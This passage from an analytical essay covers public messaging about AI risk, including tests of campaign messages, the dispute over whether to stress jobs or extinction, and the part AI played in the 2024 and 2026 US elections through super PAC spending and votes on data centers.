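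Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can greatly lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, the middle of the scale. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored better than the ones tested. The timing probably helped the messages about children, since the Raine story was only two months old.

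A MaxDiff ranking is relative, so even the best of the 18 messages could move almost no one to act. Participants in the test didn't have to sign or send anything. Seismic's own focus groups are a reason to doubt the winning theme, because people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as political and thought it was up to them to retrain.

Seismic wants public pressure for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction, so it might have preferred to find that people respond directly to warnings of extinction. But as a group of marketing veterans, it has an interest in showing that the movement needs better marketing.

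Blue Rose Research, by contrast, wanted to help Democrats win. Between January 2025 and March 2026 it tested more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts and measured how much each increased support for Democrats among survey respondents. It reports that videos with a populist message about AI did better than videos on other topics. Its slide shows the results as a chart with one dot per video and no table of effects, so it is hard to say how much better the AI videos did or how long the effect lasted.

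The sample script opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. It then promises anyone who loses a job to AI a new one with income protection up to $250,000, plus free health care and protection from losing their home. If viewers then liked Democrats more, the forecast may have frightened them or the promises may have attracted them. To separate the two effects, Blue Rose would have to show some people only the promises.

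ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accused Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". ITIF is close to the technology industry, but its criticism of the 75% figure is reasonable, since that figure goes far beyond even Amodei's forecast. It was less fair in accusing Blue Rose of burying the finding that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic. The same slide showed that 39% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and only 18% optimistic, which ITIF didn't mention.

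### Months of coverage

All of these experiments measured people's reactions right after they read or watched something. News coverage lasts for months, and its effect depends on how quickly each reaction fades. Suppose that one set of headlines raises a reader's worry by an amount *e*, that the reader sees a similar set every week, and that a share *r* of the effect survives from one week to the next. After many weeks, the total effect just after reading approaches

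total = *e* / (1 − *r*)

Hoes and Gilardi found an increase of *e* = 0.28 in February 2024. If a tenth of the effect survives each week (*r* = 0.1), a year of headlines has a total effect of 0.31, hardly more than a single set. If half survives, the total is 0.56. If nine-tenths survives, it is 2.8, enough to move someone from 1 to almost 4 on a five-point scale. The experiment didn't measure *r*, so we don't know which total is right.

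The formula also assumes that every exposure changes opinion as much as the first. The Harvard survey suggests otherwise, since people who already knew the argument changed their views much less. By 2024, most participants in any experiment had already seen news about AI, so a small effect might mean that coverage has little influence or that earlier coverage had already changed their views.

Participants in experiments also have to read what the researcher gives them. Outside an experiment, someone who dislikes the subject can skip the article, and someone who reads it may then hear a favorite podcaster dismiss it. Friends influence opinion too. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies from the 1940s onward that found people influential in their own communities swayed voters more than the mass media did.

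Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, could address some of these problems. Researchers could record what people watched and read in January, then check whether those who saw more AI news had become more worried by June than those who started with similar views but saw less. None of the studies above did this. Without such evidence, it is hard to say whether coverage caused the big increase in concern between December 2022 and August 2023. The news was full of AI in those months, but many people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time.

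### What should campaigners talk about?

Trippenbach and colleagues fear that AI could cause human extinction, but they want campaigners to start with jobs and children. They argue against starting with extinction because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger with no precedent. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. They treat *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as an exception. They say it changed opinion because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

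Their strategy works only if rules for familiar harms also help against unfamiliar ones. If a chatbot's role in a suicide leads legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, the same rules could later apply to a model that might help someone build a weapon. They point out that campaigns about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually merged into a single cause, "the environment". But they accept that legislators might stop at parental controls, which would not help control a superintelligence.

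Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks this is the more likely outcome and made his case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that popular demands, such as bans on new data centers, often make poor policy, and that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will end up dropping the issue of extinction. He also worries that such a movement would damage the experts' credibility, which he considers one of the cause's main strengths.

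Alex McCoy of Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organized groups will decide what the laws contain. Warnings about extinction haven't produced a large group on their own. Transformer estimated that a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build superintelligence drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, said "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

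In the discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that people who fear superintelligence make a grave mistake when they talk instead about something more "palatable", such as AI-assisted bioweapons. In his view, they waste the chance to explain the main danger, confuse their listeners, and come across as insincere. He also thinks they misjudge their audience, since listeners often take the real concern seriously when the speaker isn't embarrassed by it.

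Another participant called the strong version of this advice "obviously false", arguing, for example, that a bill stricter than SB 1047 would have been easier to attack. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill explicitly about extinction. He recalled thinking that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would help the public conversation more, though he said this might be hindsight.

Frank talk about extinction can also backfire badly. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn down" the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares's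 book. One attack can't show how such warnings affect readers in general, and Transformer noted that decades of dire warnings about climate change had not led to the violence one might expect.

The experiments do little to settle the argument between Leicht and Seismic because they didn't compare the policies people wanted after hearing different messages. Hou and colleagues came closest, but their readers had less faith in testing afterward, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use fear of catastrophe to win support for safety tests. A better experiment would show some people messages about children and others messages about extinction, then ask both groups about age limits, audits and a ban on superintelligence.

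## Did AI count in elections?

AI risk played almost no part in the 2024 presidential campaign. Data centers became an issue in some state elections in 2025, mostly because of electricity bills. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation also raised money that year for the 2026 midterms. In November 2026 candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, and the industry's biggest super PAC lost nearly all its close races. Even then, AI seems to have decided few votes outside local contests and ballot measures.

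### The 2024 campaign

Neither presidential candidate said much about AI in 2024. The Republican platform had two sentences on it, and in his convention speech Trump mentioned only how much electricity it would need. Kamala Harris had given a speech on AI's dangers in London in 2023, as vice president, but in her September debate with Trump she described AI as a race that America had to win. When the television networks' exit poll asked voters which issue mattered most, AI was not among the five options (democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy).

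Voters were more likely to come across AI as a campaign trick. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* described fake images of Taylor Swift supporting Trump and robocalls that used a cloned Biden voice to tell people not to vote. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) called the fear that AI would manipulate the 2024 election "rather quaint", since the president himself was now posting AI-generated pictures. The essay also noted that AI was becoming a political issue in its own right.

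### Electricity bills in 2025

AP found in its Voter Poll that the economy was voters' main concern in the November 2025 elections. The cost of electricity was one of their economic worries. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after arguing that data centers should pay their fair share of energy costs. In Georgia two Democrats easily beat Republican members of the commission that sets electricity rates.

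The Georgia result is weak evidence of concern about AI. The commission had approved six rate increases in about two years, and customers were also paying for two nuclear reactors that had gone far over budget. People could vote against the commissioners over their bills without having any opinion about AI. Even people who blamed data centers could do so, because a data center's effect on bills doesn't depend on whether it trains AI models or stores videos.

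The two kinds of anger are getting harder to separate, though, because AI affects other prices besides electricity. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that AI was also raising the cost of computer memory and construction workers, and that 81% of economists in one survey expected it to add to inflation over the next year. A voter who names the cost of living as the top issue may be reacting partly to AI. But cheaper power and memory would satisfy that voter without reducing the risk of bioweapons or loss of control.

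### The money

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. It wants one federal law to override state AI laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had together given another $25 million. *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) lists OpenAI itself among the companies funding such groups, but Gage lists a donation from the Brockmans rather than the company. Other donors included the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

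Meta set up its own committees for state elections, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for the rest of the country.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a bill to regulate AI. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, announced in the same week that they were running for Congress, more than a year before the election. It also reported that Bores made the group's opposition part of his campaign, arguing that his readiness to resist donors who wanted no action on AI could nudge Democratic leaders.

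In November 2025 two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First, a network to support candidates of both parties who favor AI safety rules. Its main backer was another AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Amodei and some of the company's researchers gave to the network's super PACs. The contest was therefore partly between rival AI companies and their investors, as well as between the industry and its critics.

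Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026. According to an analysis by The Intercept, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose him. It is hard to say whether the spending caused his loss, because both sides spent heavily and the race had nine candidates at one point. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", although the campaign against him was meant to keep regulation off the agenda.

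### How money can win when voters aren't paying attention

The AI industry modeled its election spending on the cryptocurrency industry's. In 2024 crypto companies funded Fairshake, a super PAC that, with its affiliates, spent more than $130 million on an issue hardly any voters cared about. They spent about $40 million of that against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto critic. When he lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

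A super PAC can discourage lawmakers from opposing an industry without mentioning that industry in its ads. If voters are worried about immigration, a crypto or AI group can attack a candidate over immigration. Other lawmakers know why the group really chose its target, and may decide that a vote against the industry isn't worth the risk.

To see when this threat should work, let *v* be the share of voters a lawmaker would lose by siding with the industry, *a* the share that hostile ads would cost, and *p* the chance that the industry runs those ads if the lawmaker opposes it. A lawmaker who thinks only about reelection should side with the industry when

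*p* × *a* > *v*

In a hypothetical case, a lawmaker who opposes the industry has a one in two chance of being targeted by ads, which would lose them 3% of voters. If the lawmaker sides with the industry, 1% of voters would switch over the issue. Opposing the industry would lose 1.5% of voters on average, so the lawmaker sides with it, even if 80% of constituents tell pollsters that they want regulation. If 2% would switch, the lawmaker would do better to oppose the industry. This is why, for a group trying to frighten Congress, the issue's salience to voters matters more than their concern about it, and a few large, visible defeats can be more useful than money spread over many seats.

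The lawmaker's estimate of *a* may be too high, and super PACs have reason to keep it high. Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so Brown might have lost even without Fairshake's spending. White also describes how the group spends fairly small sums in races its preferred candidates are almost certain to win, then advertises its success rate, which it put at 91% in 2024. In July 2025, with votes from both parties, Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of the dollar). The industry's political spending probably helped the law pass, though some lawmakers supported it for other reasons.

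Nobody spent much to oppose the crypto industry, an advantage the AI industry lacked. By November 6, 2026, the AI industry's super PACs had spent $27.9 million, while groups favoring AI safety or attacking the industry's influence had spent $44.4 million, according to Gage's count of official spending reports. AI companies also faced a public that already had opinions about their product and, increasingly, about data centers.

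### AI in the midterm campaign

AI was a "newly prominent issue" in the 2026 midterms, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. It reported that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

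The clearest votes on an AI-related question were local. Gage counted 41 ballot measures on data centers, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and voters went against the data centers in 40. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the election, put that number at 39. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while voters in Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on operators seeking tax breaks. The industry's only win in Gage's count was in Harwood, North Dakota. People tend to organize such measures where opposition is already strong, so the results may overstate opposition in a typical town. The measures also concern land, power and taxes, and none of these examples was a vote on how companies should test their models.

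### What the exit polls can show

Voters' answers about the importance of data centers varied widely with the question. In an NBC News poll in October 2026, 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, Reason reported. In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage.

Both results can be right, because the exit poll question comes closer to measuring concern than salience. *Reason* argued that the 3% was a sign of growth, because nobody would have given that answer in 2024, and that anger over data centers was adding to the larger anger about prices. That's plausible, but it suggests the vote was more about the cost of living than about AI.

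Voters can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. A Democrat who has never voted for a Republican can sincerely say that data centers mattered a lot. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed having a data center built in their community, including most Republicans, who still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The issue evidently wasn't decisive for those Republicans. CBS also found that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but this would probably be true even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, since most voters opposed data centers and Democrats won easily.

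A Hart Research poll for Climate Power, a campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (2026) reported that voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue, so the advantage may have little to do with data centers in particular.

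There were bigger reasons than AI for the Democratic landslide. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported that most voters in the same survey were exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

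Reason also cited an analysis of campaign ads that found Democrats who emphasized data centers did worse than those who didn't. The magazine suggested that Republicans had turned against data centers too, leaving Democrats with less of a contrast to offer. Democrats in harder races may also have been more willing to try the subject. Either way, the analysis gives no sign that the ads won many extra votes.

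### What the super PACs' results show

Leading the Future's biggest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Andrews called her "Data Center Darline." The group spent $3.2 million on Graham according to official records, or $4.8 million according to press reports.

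The table gives the general-election results that Gage reports for the main groups.

| Group | Backers or leaders | Result, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Four named Democrats won; four of five named Republicans lost |
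| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six of its targets lost |

Party explains most of these results better than AI does. Public First supported safety-minded candidates in both parties, and the Democrats it supported won while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First supported. Moskowitz's win suggests that voters were not punishing candidates for taking the industry's money.

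The perfect records of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are also less impressive than they look. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the 11 defeats involved ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, whose defeat a Democratic wave can't explain. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

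For the same reason, three losses don't prove that Leading the Future's money was useless or harmful. Even in an ordinary year, a group that backed three candidates with even chances would lose all three races one time in eight. Leading the Future had also spent only $7.4 million on the general election by late October and still had $34 million available, according to Bot Mutiny. The crypto industry's spending is a better test because it was so much larger. White reports that the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a terrible one, which suggests that Fairshake had claimed too much credit in 2024.

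### Did AI decide votes?

Analysts disagreed about how much AI had affected the 2026 midterms. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed their victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in "certain local races and ballot measures".

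Hashim's judgment fits the evidence better if "decided" means that people would otherwise have voted differently. AI could still have added a little to a victory that Democrats would have won without it. None of the exit polls or campaign records can show how much on their own, but researchers could compare the shift toward Democrats between 2024 and 2026 in districts with a planned data center and similar districts without one.

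The election may matter more for what lawmakers believe about AI than for how many votes the issue moved. Hashim expects them to fear the industry's super PACs less and so to pass stronger safety legislation in 2027, though Trump would have to sign it. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Lawmakers may now think that hostile ads hurt them less and that siding with the industry hurts them more. Leading the Future told reporters that "2028 will show who actually cares", and it ended the election with more than $20 million unspent.
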